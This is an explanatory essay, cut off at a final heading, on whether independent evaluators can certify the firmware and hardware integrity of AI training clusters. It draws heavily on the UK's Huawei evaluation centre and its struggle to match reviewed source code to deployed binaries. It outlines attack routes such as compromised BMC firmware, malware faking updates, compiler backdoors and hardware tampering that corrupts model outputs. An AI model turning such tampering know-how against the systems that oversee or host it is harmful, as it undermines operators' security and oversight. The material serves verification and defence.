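# Can outside evaluators certify the hardware and firmware integrity of AI training clusters?

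## What there is to certify in a training cluster

A training cluster is a group of linked computers that a company uses to train one AI model. Most of the arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The biggest clusters contain hundreds of thousands of accelerators, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A cluster also contains ordinary processors, disks, and equipment for networking, power and cooling. Nearly all of these parts contain firmware, which is software stored in the device itself that starts the device and controls it at a level below the operating system.

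Firmware runs with high privileges and survives a reinstallation of the operating system, and sometimes even a change of disks. For these reasons, Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, reported that compromised firmware could affect a model and its reasoning without being detected by ordinary security tools. The report followed a demonstration by NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, and the security company Eclypsium. On the same day, Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reported for CNN that hacked hardware can make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. Eclypsium has an interest in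 the result because it sells tools that check firmware, and the CNN story concerns chatbots in service rather than models in training. But an accelerator's memory also holds the model during training, so an attacker with the same access could presumably reach it then.

An outside evaluator is a body independent of both the equipment's maker and its operator, the company that runs it. Such an evaluator can examine a training cluster and provide assurance, which means justified confidence in a stated claim. Assurance is always short of proof and limited to what the evaluator examined, so its value depends heavily on how the claim is worded and which parts of the cluster it covers.

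### One server, from chip to network

NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, is a convenient example because the company publishes an inventory of the server's firmware. The *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* divides the machine into two trays. The GPU tray holds the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that pass data between them, and a management controller for the tray. The motherboard tray holds the main processors, which run the operating system. Their boot firmware, called BIOS or, in its modern form, UEFI, initialises the hardware and loads the operating system.

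The motherboard tray also holds the baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC is a small computer with its own firmware, operating system and network address, as TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) explains. Administrators use it to monitor, restart and repair a server remotely, even when the main processor is off. It can change BIOS settings, install firmware updates and control how the server boots. The BMC's own firmware often comes from an outside vendor. The firmware that NVIDIA's security researchers studied in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* came from American Megatrends (AMI).

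Firmware also runs on parts that few people outside the trade think of as computers. The release notes in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* have 25 entries for this one server model. They include power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, data switches from Broadcom, signal repeaters from Astera Labs, network cards from Intel, and solid-state drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. They also include several programmable logic chips and several roots of trust, which are components that check the others and whose own correct behaviour has to be assumed. Some entries are alternatives, such as the five drive models from three makers, so two servers sold under the same name may contain different firmware.

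The number of items to certify grows quickly with scale. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, and an inventory in the system's firmware guide (NVIDIA, 2025) shows 33 separately versioned items in a single four-GPU tray, a few of which are stored settings rather than programs. A rack has 18 such trays, or almost 600 items, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs on the same pattern would have more than 800,000. These totals exclude the network switches, each of which has a BMC, boot firmware and an operating system, and the power shelves, where both the supplies and the shelf controller carry firmware.

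Two networks connect the servers. One carries training traffic over links such as NVLink within a rack and InfiniBand between racks. The other is for management and connects the BMCs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) singles out the management layer because a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster. Storage systems, which have firmware in their drives and controllers, hold the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model saved in case of a breakdown. The building also has controllers for power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson leave those to a separate effort, but note that an attack on them could shut down the data centre. IAPS includes cables, cooling and power systems among the things an attacker might tamper with before installation.

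An evaluator has to decide which components a certificate covers. Certifying only the accelerators is the obvious choice but a poor one, because it would leave out the BMC, which can replace the boot firmware of the accelerators' server.

### Source code, binaries, hashes and signatures

Programmers write firmware as source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the sequence of machine instructions that the device executes. Vendors usually deliver only the binary. Experts can study a binary directly, as NVIDIA's researchers did with AMI's BMC firmware, but they have to reconstruct what the code does. An evaluator who does get the source code cannot tell from the source alone whether the binary in the product was compiled from it.

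A cryptographic hash helps identify a binary. It is a short number that anyone can calculate from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check that they hold the same firmware by comparing a few dozen characters.

A digital signature also identifies the sender. The vendor keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to sign the hash of each release. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. Many devices make this check themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes secure boot, in which a device stores the vendor's public key in read-only memory and loads only firmware with a valid signature. A signature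 shows where the code came from but provides no evidence of its quality.

### Four claims under one word

"Integrity" is the usual word for what a certificate would promise, and it covers at least four different claims:

1. The device is genuine, that is, it comes from the maker whose name it bears.
2. Its silicon matches the maker's design.
3. It runs the firmware that the vendor released.
4. That firmware and that design contain no serious weakness, whether by accident or because somebody planted it.

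A counterfeit part in a server fails certification, and *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) includes counterfeit chips among the dangers to AI hardware. But a genuine chip can also be faulty. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass today's manufacturing tests, and that some of these go on to produce incorrect arithmetic without any warning, a fault that engineers call silent data corruption. A genuine chip can also contain a hardware trojan, which is a deliberate and hidden change to a chip's design or manufacture.

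Even silicon built exactly as designed will run whatever firmware somebody manages to install. From 2020 the security firm Amnpardaz investigated intrusions in which attackers had hidden malicious code in the firmware of iLO, the BMC in HP's servers. When administrators tried to update that firmware, the malware simulated the update and displayed a false new version number (The Record, 2021). *DIVD-2021-00039*, a notice from a Dutch institute that tracks vulnerabilities, called this the first known discovery of its kind for iLO (Hulshof, 2021). Anybody who looked closely could have noticed that the attackers' fake screen imitated an out-of-date version of HP's page. But an inspector who only queried the device for its version number would have received the number the malware supplied.

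Firmware can be the vendor's own release, with the correct hash and signature, and still be insecure. In March 2025 AMI disclosed a flaw that let attackers remotely bypass the login of its BMC firmware (NVD, *CVE-2024-54085*). The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and in June it became the first BMC flaw on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that HPE's Cray XD670 was among the servers affected. An evaluator who certified in February 2025 that one of these machines ran the vendor's genuine firmware would have been right, but the machine would still have been vulnerable to this attack.

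This was not an isolated case. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the AMI package they studied. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 runZero disclosed more than a dozen new BMC flaws, affecting HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo and Huawei among others, and counted 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) describes a flaw made public in October, with a severity of 9.5, in boot firmware that most server vendors use. All of these flaws count against the fourth claim, whether or not anyone planted them. A competent saboteur would want a planted weakness to look like a programmer's mistake, and the two can look identical.

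These claims depend on one another, so an evaluator cannot settle the first three and leave the last, which is the hardest, for later. The code that checks a firmware signature is itself firmware, and it can be faulty. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records a flaw in how a Supermicro BMC validated updates, which allowed an attacker to install altered firmware. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that the flaw bypassed Supermicro's fix for an earlier vulnerability in the same check. A statement that a server runs only released firmware therefore assumes that the checking code is sound. Similarly, attestation, in which a device signs a report of the firmware it has loaded, is only as trustworthy as the chip that does the signing.

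### Outside attackers, suppliers and operators

How much of this an evaluator can take on trust depends on whom it suspects.

If the threat is an outside attacker, the evaluator can work with the vendor and the operator. The vendor can supply the correct hash for every release, the operator can give the evaluator access to the machines, and much of the work is comparing what is on the machines with what should be there. A valid signature is good evidence as long as nobody has stolen the vendor's key and the checking code works. Outside attackers range from criminals to the most capable states, which the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND, SL5, is meant to address. A disloyal employee is an in-between case, because they have the operator's access but act without its consent.

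If the supplier itself is under suspicion, an evaluator can't rely on its word. A supplier that planted a weakness would sign the result like any other release, and every hash would match. The evaluator would need the source code, the chip designs, and some way to check that the delivered product matches them. Britain attempted the software part of this when it examined Huawei's telecoms equipment at a centre called HCSEC. With an AI server, it is hard even to know which supplier to suspect, because the DGX B200 inventory alone includes eight companies besides NVIDIA, and an honest supplier may have an intruder in its own factory. It is also hard to make suppliers disclose their code and designs. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that buyers have less leverage where only a few companies make the key AI hardware, and IAPS notes that secret designs make AI chips difficult for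 independent researchers to study.

The operator is in some ways the hardest party to guard against, because it has the machines, holds the administrators' passwords, and can update firmware through the BMC or from the operating system. It also decides what a visitor sees. An operator could show an evaluator a room of clean servers and train its model in another, so the evaluator would have to establish that the equipment it examined is the equipment in use. The security features of commercial chips are of limited help because, as Ruiloba Portilla notes, their makers do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, such as the operator.

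### Who would ask for a certificate

An AI company that rents a cluster worries mainly about the cloud provider. It wants to know that the provider has not tampered with the machines and has kept others from doing so. The provider buys hardware from suppliers it cannot inspect and rents it to tenants who may run malicious code. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" on shared systems: users want their data kept private, model owners fear theft and sabotage, and operators fear the tenants. A certificate that satisfies one party may be of little use to the others.

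IAPS argues that a security standard for AI data centres would let governments set conditions for procurement and export, and would let companies show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. Ruiloba Portilla writes that oversight now relies heavily on what AI companies choose to report, so a regulator seeking certification distrusts the operator's reports about itself. The regulator may trust a domestic chip maker, though a foreign customer of the same data centre may not.

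A rival state has the least information to work from. If two governments agreed to limit how they train AI, each would want evidence about clusters on the other's territory, and it would have to suspect the operator, the government behind the operator, and quite possibly the suppliers. It would need all four claims from an evaluator that both sides accept, while the host would worry that the inspectors might steal its secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, by Aarne at IAPS, adds a more mundane obstacle. Much of the technology for verification exists in some form, but nobody has standardised it, and governments cannot really agree on a property that no standard defines.

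## Setting up an independent evaluator: the UK's Huawei centre

The fullest public record of a government examining equipment from a supplier it distrusted comes from British telephone networks. In 2003 BT, which ran large parts of the country's telecoms infrastructure, began a £10 billion upgrade and told officials that Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker, was interested in supplying it. BT awarded Huawei a contract in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers about the security concerns until January 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies. BT managed the risk with its own security teams and help from GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over the agency's role.

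By 2010 Huawei was selling to other British operators besides BT. In February the government proposed that the company set up a centre to examine its products, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that November. According to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013), the centre was meant to give other operators the protection that BT already had.

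The Cabinet Office told the committee that it wanted to reduce the risk of using Huawei equipment to roughly that of using equipment from established manufacturers, including large American ones. Nobody expected the centre to find every vulnerability. GCHQ wanted it to concentrate on updates, where it thought malicious code was most likely to be hidden, and to sample new hardware and software at random. The government also relied on other defences, such as limits on where in a network an operator could put Huawei equipment.

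### Huawei's staff, GCHQ's instructions

Huawei owned the centre, paid all its costs and employed its staff. But under the 2010 arrangement with the government, the centre's primary obligation was to meet GCHQ's assurance requirements, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). Staff had to be UK nationals and obtain Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services hold. GCHQ sponsored the clearances, which gave it a veto over recruits. The first director had worked at GCHQ for 40 years. GCHQ told the committee that he alone controlled the centre's budget, and that no Chinese national had a say in the pay, bonuses or promotion of its technical staff.

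Huawei's headquarters worried about letting all of its product and platform code out of China, and the centre did not download the first platform code until March 2012, 16 months after it opened. GCHQ called this a "major issue". Use of the centre was voluntary, and in 2013 only three of the five operators with Huawei equipment were using it.

The Intelligence and Security Committee was unhappy with the whole design. Until its members asked, they had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it. They wrote that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide, or be seen to provide, the necessary assurance, and they strongly recommended that GCHQ employ the staff itself. Failing that, they wanted GCHQ to audit the centre's work and the government to help choose its staff.

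GCHQ preferred to keep the centre's staff as Huawei employees. It argued that employees had more influence over the company's engineers than outside testers did, and that they could see Huawei's defect database directly, which companies almost never allow third parties to do. The committee replied that GCHQ was comparing the staff with outside contractors, when the alternative was GCHQ itself. Huawei might have commercial reasons to hide defects from another company, but not from an intelligence agency. The committee also noted that better engineering gives the UK no extra protection against vulnerabilities that somebody creates on purpose. This last point seems the strongest, because influence over a supplier's engineers only helps if the supplier wants the flaws fixed.

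The government asked its National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, to review the matter, and he sided with GCHQ on the staffing. His review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), concludes that having Huawei employ the staff was the best way to keep complete access to products, code and engineers, although it appeared to create conflicts of interest. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone outside the company. Taxpayers might also become liable for losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers. Darroch found Huawei's cooperation exemplary after some early difficulties, and judged that accidental design weaknesses or coding errors could explain all the vulnerabilities found by then. This is only weak evidence that Huawei planted none of them, because a planted weakness can look just like an error.

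### A board with Huawei as deputy chair

Darroch did agree that the centre needed closer supervision. He recommended that GCHQ chair the panel that selects its senior staff, that auditors check the centre's independence every year, and that a new Oversight Board supervise it. The Board first met in 2014. A senior GCHQ official, later the head of the NCSC, chaired it, and Ryan Ding, an executive director of Huawei, was deputy chair. The other members came from government departments, Huawei's British business, the centre itself, and BT and Vodafone, two of the operators that bought Huawei's equipment.

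The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final decision if members disagreed, so Huawei could not veto its conclusions. Huawei had more power over appointments. The chair and deputy chair both had to approve the auditor, although the government paid for the audit. GCHQ and Huawei also had to agree on each senior appointment. When the first director retired, Huawei drafted the job description, GCHQ agreed to it, and a panel of two GCHQ officials and one Huawei executive chose David Pollington, formerly of Microsoft. He then travelled to Shenzhen, where Huawei ratified his appointment. The government thought the process took too long.

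### Deciding what to examine

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) gives the most detailed description of the centre's two main kinds of evaluation. In a product evaluation, staff tested one product on its own, without information about where an operator would use it. Automated tools did much of this work. They scanned the source code, sent malformed messages to the product's external connections, and compared its settings with the declared security baseline. The centre mostly used this method for updates to products it had already evaluated and for products that would be hard for an attacker to reach.

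A solution evaluation examines products as part of an operator's network. The staff reproduce the operator's design, where possible with its real configuration, and identify areas of interest based on the equipment's role and earlier defects. They then attack the system and revise these areas as they learn more. This takes far more skilled work, and the centre planned only four a year.

To choose among products, the centre and GCHQ developed a scheme in 2015 that scored equipment on impact and on how likely somebody was to exploit a vulnerability. The impact score depended on how widely operators had deployed a type of equipment and how sensitive the information it handled was. The likelihood score depended on how easily an attacker could reach the equipment or the data passing through it. The radio access network, which connects mobile phones to the operator's network, was rated a significant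 risk and received a matching share of the effort. The scheme wasn't specific to Huawei, so an evaluator could in principle apply it to the parts of a training cluster. A BMC, for example, would score high on impact because it can replace other firmware, and its likelihood score would depend on who can reach the management network.

The operators, the NCSC and the centre agreed each year's evaluation programme together, partly so that one operator's commercial deadlines would not dominate it. The NCSC signed off the programme. The Board did not normally see the full programme, because that would reveal the operators' plans for new services. The NCSC also wanted the centre to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that the centre was meeting this target in 2019.

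| Year | Product evaluations | Other work and staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | 4 solution evaluations; 25 staff |
| 2015 | 10 | 4 solution evaluations; about 30 staff |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 solution evaluations finished, of 5 started |
| 2018 | 39 | Move to larger premises completed |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 solution evaluations; 39 staff at year's end |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 solution evaluations; 39 staff at year's end |

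The fall in 2020 was mainly due to the pandemic. Staff could do the core work only inside the secure building, and social distancing limited how many could be there at once. In 2019, the busiest year, the centre completed about one product evaluation per employee, as well as the solution evaluations and several special reports that the NCSC requested.

The centre constantly struggled to recruit staff. Between April and December 2015 it received 359 applications, interviewed 115 people by telephone and 29 in person, and made 12 offers. Nine accepted, but one withdrew before starting. The vetting requirement was a large part of the problem. Recruitment agencies put forward 67 people who did not meet the basic conditions for vetting, and three people failed vetting after starting work, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). Vetting typically took six months, during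 which new staff worked under escort. An evaluator of AI hardware would presumably have to recruit from an equally small pool, and would have to cover many more suppliers than HCSEC, which examined only Huawei's products.

From 2012 the centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. The NCSC used them to assess the national risk, the operators to manage their networks, and Huawei to fix the defects. The drawback is that a supplier under suspicion learns immediately which of its weaknesses an evaluator has found. The rules therefore allowed the centre to delay telling Huawei about a vulnerability of national significance until the British side had dealt with it. The centre did this in 2019.

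The centre could not stop an operator from using a product. In one case an operator installed a system for handling text messages despite problems with its evaluation, and was expected to upgrade to a version that the centre could evaluate. The operator had still not upgraded when the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in July 2018.

### What the auditors checked

Each year the Board commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine whether the centre could operate without undue influence from the rest of Huawei. The auditors looked at budgeting, staffing, procurement, evaluation planning, Huawei's cooperation and the reporting of results. They took as given that the centre had to work within a budget agreed with Huawei. Every year they or the Board concluded that the arrangements for independence were working.

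By agreement with the Board, the auditors did not assess whether the overall arrangement was appropriate, whether the staff were competent or whether their testing was good. The agreed scope also excluded physical access to the centre and access to its computer systems. GCHQ and later the NCSC reviewed technical competence themselves and repeatedly praised the centre's expertise as world class, but they also directed its work, so theirs was not an outside opinion. The building met the government's standards for a secure facility, but an owner could still watch an evaluator's work through the evaluator's computers without interfering with its budget. The audits provide no evidence on whether this happened.

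The auditors found mostly small lapses within their scope. In the first audit, they found four people working at the centre without full clearance because of a backlog in the government's vetting system. They also found that Huawei UK's senior management had been calculating staff bonuses, and that the centre's managers learned the amounts only after Huawei had issued them. This seems inconsistent with GCHQ's assurance to the committee that the centre managed its technical staff entirely itself. The HCSEC Oversight Board rated the risk as low, and the centre's managers agreed to review future bonuses.

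The audit for 2017 found, for the second year running, no record that the NCSC had approved the evaluation plan. Huawei's finance system also showed higher spending by the centre than the centre's own accounts did. In 2019, Huawei received three reports before the NCSC or the operators did. The centre had rated the issues in all three as low impact, and it has since changed its reporting system to prevent a repeat.

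Huawei had agreed to deliver hardware and software within set periods after the centre requested them, but the audits for 2017 to 2020 all found late deliveries. In the 2017 audit, four hardware requests had taken longer than the agreed 12 weeks, and the centre told the auditors that the limit was "aspirational". The HCSEC Oversight Board reported the following year that late delivery was the only finding for 2018. In 2019, 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests were late, and one of the software delays held up a scheduled review. In 2020, 6 of 9 hardware requests were late. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) lists the problem as unresolved from previous years, but the Board was satisfied that it had not affected the centre's work. Nine requests are too few to show much of a trend, especially during a pandemic, but four years of the same finding suggest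 that the Board had no effective way to make Huawei meet a deadline.

The 2020 audit also found a lapse in the Letter of Authority through which Huawei gave the centre's managing director the power to manage money, hiring and purchasing. The letter expired on 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it. The lapse appears to have caused no problems, but it shows that the centre's independence rested on powers that Huawei delegated and had to keep renewing. US sanctions had led Huawei to move the centre into a separate company in November 2020, but this did not remove the dependence, because Huawei indirectly owned that company too.

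The auditors' four findings that year did not include a more serious problem. In 2020 a "contractual matter", connected with uncertainty about a telecoms security bill then before Parliament, limited in practice the NCSC's freedom to decide which products the centre examined. The HCSEC Oversight Board did not explain what the contract was or which products it affected. It wrote that no contract or negotiation should unduly constrain the NCSC's choice, and that Huawei understood this position, but it still concluded that the centre continued to provide effective, independent oversight. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the restriction, because even a completely honest evaluation is of limited use if a contract can stop the evaluator from examining certain products.

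### Should the supplier pay?

The centre's record gives some support to both sides of the argument over supplier funding. The best evidence for its independence is that it kept producing results that embarrassed its owner, Huawei. From 2018 the Board reported that it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment because of defects in the company's engineering. The Board agreed those reports unanimously, including its Huawei executives. A supplier that controlled its evaluator would presumably have prevented this. But reporting careless engineering is an easier test of independence than reporting sabotage, and as far as the public record shows, the centre never had to report sabotage.

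Supplier funding also spares the public the cost, but a supplier that pays for an evaluation has an obvious incentive to overstate its result. In its reply to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report, Huawei presented the centre as proof of its openness and wrote that the report showed its equipment "has no backdoors". The Board's own statements were narrower. Its next report recorded the NCSC's view that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects identified, which did not cover weaknesses that the centre had not found.

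The objection to supplier funding is that the supplier can put pressure on the evaluator without asking it to change a finding. GCHQ told the committee in 2013 that senior Huawei staff had at times tried to reduce the overheads of the arrangement. Huawei also approved the centre's headcount and new premises, set bonuses for a time, and supplied the equipment for testing. The auditors found no evidence that Huawei used any of these to influence a result, but a staff shortage or late equipment delivery can reduce what an evaluator finds even if nobody intends it.

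Funding and employment are separate questions, however, and the strongest arguments for HCSEC's design concern employment. The committee had first imagined that Huawei would pay the staff and GCHQ would employ them, which would have saved the same public money. That arrangement would have removed the problems with bonuses and the Letter of Authority, though not those with deliveries. Its main drawback would have been reduced access, because of Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with its suppliers. Huawei could perhaps have renegotiated those agreements, but with hundreds of suppliers this would have taken a long time.

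Either version depends on a supplier that wants something from the government. Huawei accepted the centre because it hoped to win British contracts and reassure other countries. A dominant maker of AI accelerators has less reason to accept such a centre. Staffing would also be harder if the evaluator had to satisfy more than one government. British intelligence vetted everyone at HCSEC, which made the staff acceptable to Britain but would probably lead a rival state to distrust them.

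## Matching the reviewed source code to the software in service

HCSEC's staff read Huawei's source code in Banbury, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. Reading source code proves nothing about a piece of equipment until someone shows that the code produced the binary inside it. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* described the danger that Huawei could give reviewers a "clean" version of its software and put a version with a backdoor, a hidden means of access, into telecoms networks.

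An honest supplier can also provide source code that doesn't match its product. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders at SolarWinds, an American software company, had inserted malicious code into a product while the company's machines were compiling it. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers. A reviewer who read the company's stored source code would not have found the malicious code. A disorganised supplier may also send the wrong files, so that the evaluator reports flaws the product doesn't have and misses real ones.

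The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* calls end-to-end assurance "impossible" without a process showing that the source code and build environment (the machines and tools that compile the code) produce the deployed binary.

### How a repeatable build works

The usual remedy is for the evaluator to compile the code and compare the result with the supplier's product. This works only if the build is repeatable, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. Builds of large products rarely start out repeatable, because the output depends on much more than the source code.

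The supplier first has to specify which version of the source code is under review. It should have a version control system, which records every change and lets an engineer retrieve the exact files behind any release. The evaluator needs all of those files, including the build scripts and any code from other companies. It can hash the whole set to help settle any later dispute over what the supplier delivered.

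Next, both sides agree on which tools to use, including their versions and settings. The same source will often compile to different instructions if the compiler's version or settings change. Some compilers are also non-deterministic and can give different output on two consecutive runs. For example, a compiler that works on many files at once might write out the results in the order they finish. Engineers have to reconfigure or replace these compilers.

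The build should then start on a clean machine, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that engineers can reset to a known state. Otherwise, the build may pick up files left over from earlier work, and the product will contain code that was not in the delivered source.

The evaluator compiles the code on its own premises, preferably without an internet connection, because a build that downloads components could download different ones next time. It then compares the hash of its binary with the hash of the supplier's. If the two match, no further comparison is needed.

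If the hashes differ, the evaluator has to find and explain each difference. Many are harmless, such as the date, machine name or folder path that compilers often write into the binary. The evaluator's copy will also lack the supplier's digital signature, because only the supplier has the private key. The evaluator can remove the cause of a difference and build again, or show that the difference doesn't affect what the program does.

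Two gaps remain even after a perfect match. The operator may have installed something other than the release that the evaluator compared, so somebody has to check the installed copy too, either directly or by attestation. The build tools may also be compromised. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, with no trace in their source code. If the evaluator uses the supplier's compromised compiler, it will reproduce the backdoor exactly, and the hashes will match. The evaluator therefore has to examine the tools as well, or obtain them from somewhere the supplier does not control.

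### "Equivalent" is weaker than "identical"

In the British programme, the HCSEC Oversight Board defined binary equivalence as the ability to build a product at HCSEC into a binary "equivalent to (not necessarily identical to)" Huawei's official release. The board regarded this as an interim step because Huawei's build process was so complex.

Anyone can check in a few seconds whether two files are identical, without trusting whoever first compared them. If the files differ, calling them equivalent depends on an expert's judgement that the remaining differences do not matter. That judgement could be wrong, because very small differences can matter a great deal. In the machine code of ordinary Intel and AMD processors, the short instructions for "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit, and changing that bit could make a password check accept every wrong password. Explaining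 99% of the differences between two binaries therefore does not show that they are 99% equivalent.

A third party also has to trust the evaluator's finding of equivalence unless the evaluator publishes its reasoning, which may not be possible without revealing the supplier's code. That would be a serious drawback in a certificate meant to convince a rival government.

### Six years with part of the code

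HCSEC first tried to demonstrate binary equivalence in 2011, the year after it opened, and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board explained in its 2020 report that a delivery team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting the source code for the features that UK operators had bought and sending only that to Banbury.

A company could plausibly do this to reduce how much it sends abroad, and the Board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything. But it meant Huawei chose which code its evaluator saw. It also undermines Kim Darroch's 2013 argument for letting Huawei employ the staff, because the complete access to code that he wanted to keep apparently did not exist.

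The early public reports gave little sign of trouble. The HCSEC Oversight Board mentioned in 2015 that the centre had developed tools for binary equivalence. In 2016 the Board called binary equivalence "very challenging" but wrote that the initial work "shows promise". It also described a tool that picked out the code that contributed to a product from a "massive oversubscription" of other code. Huawei's deliveries thus seem to have contained much irrelevant code while leaving out some that HCSEC needed.

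In December 2016 Huawei committed to provide the full code and build environments and to deliver binary equivalence for all products. In July 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board told the UK National Security Adviser that HCSEC had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. A year later the Board lowered this to "limited assurance", partly because nobody could trace the software in British networks back to the code that HCSEC had examined.

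By then Huawei had sent all the source code again, finishing three months before the December 2017 deadline. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. But the Board's 2020 report says only that full code "appears" to have been provided since 2017. The caution is reasonable, because an evaluator cannot be sure it has all of a product's source code until it has built the product from that code.

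The vulnerabilities that HCSEC found before 2017 were still real, but the code in which it found none is less reassuring, because some of the code in the product may never have reached Banbury.

### One repeatable build, which nobody could use

Having the full source code was not enough to match it to the software in service, because Huawei could not reliably repeat its own builds. The NCSC and HCSEC asked the company to analyse four products from different product groups, and all four had the same engineering faults. In 2017 HCSEC left three new posts unfilled because the work was so uncertain that it did not know what skills it would need.

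After what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "significant effort from all sides", one of the four products could be built repeatedly from source to match the official release. It was a broadband head end, the equipment at the operator's end of customers' broadband lines. In July 2018 the Board said it expected the other three to follow in the first half of 2018, and all remaining products by mid-2020.

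The programme had barely advanced by the next report, in March 2019. HCSEC had matched only one build to its source, the repeatable version of the head end, and no UK operator had been able to install it because it depended on versions of other software or equipment that British networks did not have. Huawei had delivered binaries labelled as official releases for the other three products, which were for 4G base stations, the 4G core and optical transmission. HCSEC had not finished checking any of them. It had started on the 4G core only at the end of 2018 and had put off the optical product until 2019.

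HCSEC's staff looked for the underlying causes, and the HCSEC Oversight Board published what they found:

- **Unclean build machines.** Many of Huawei's virtual machines already contained source code, sometimes irrelevant, and remnants of earlier builds before a new build began.
- **Unsuitable tools.** Many tools were well past the end of their makers' support. Some compiled non-deterministically, or changed how they optimised the code according to settings on the machine. Engineers had installed some tools several times over, or on machines that did not need them.
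- **Poor version control.** Different teams managed their code in different ways. Components with the same version number contained significant differences, and some components went back to an older version when the product as a whole moved to a newer one.

Version control is part of configuration management, the practice of tracking every file, tool and setting that goes into a product. The British authorities had demanded since 2010 that Huawei do this properly. HCSEC described many of the same faults in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected at the time.

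These faults would be a problem even if everyone trusted Huawei. A company that doesn't know exactly what went into a build cannot be sure that a fix made in one version has reached the others. Operators also worried that software with similar version numbers might differ from one network to another. The NCSC concluded that there was "no end-to-end integrity in the products as delivered by Huawei".

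The Board also questioned whether the binary equivalence programme was worth continuing. HCSEC and the NCSC agreed that it would be better to redesign the build process from scratch. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* described the discovery of these problems as a sign that the HCSEC model was working, and the Board took a similar view. That view is fair to HCSEC's engineers, who had to work out the build process largely from the outside. But operators had been running the equipment throughout the eight years since the first failed attempt.

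### Eight builds, and eight again

Results improved during 2019. HCSEC wrote five reports on binary equivalence that year, and the HCSEC Oversight Board announced in 2020 that the centre had verified it across eight product builds. Huawei had simplified and significantly improved its build process for certain products. It also promised binary equivalence for the official releases of all the carrier products it sold in the UK from December 2020.

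In the next report, from 2021, the HCSEC Oversight Board again gives a figure of eight. It says that during 2020 Huawei provided products for eight builds whose source code HCSEC could easily link to the deployed product, with any differences easy to explain. Neither report names the builds, and some or all of them may be the same, so the two figures should not be added together. The 2021 report repeats the promise about December 2020, but it covers events only up to the end of that month, so it cannot show whether Huawei kept the promise.

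Eight builds are few compared with the 42 product evaluations HCSEC completed in 2019, although a build and an evaluation are not quite equivalent. Huawei maintained many versions, which added to the work. In 2019 HCSEC had to analyse five versions of the company's 5G base station for four British operators. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the patches that distinguished them were extremely large. Each version would need its own match between source and binary.

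The NCSC's main complaint in 2020 was that binary equivalence remained a "bespoke project" for the UK instead of a normal output of Huawei's build process, so the NCSC had no confidence that Huawei would keep it up. The complaint seems justified, because a match between source and binary is valid for only one release. Evidence that engineers assemble by hand is out of date as soon as the supplier issues a patch, whereas a build process that produces the evidence automatically does so for every update.

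A verified build establishes only that the evaluators' findings about the code apply to the product, and in Huawei's case those findings were mostly unflattering. The eight builds did not show that the products were good, and the HCSEC Oversight Board had already warned that the link between source and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

### Was Huawei unusual?

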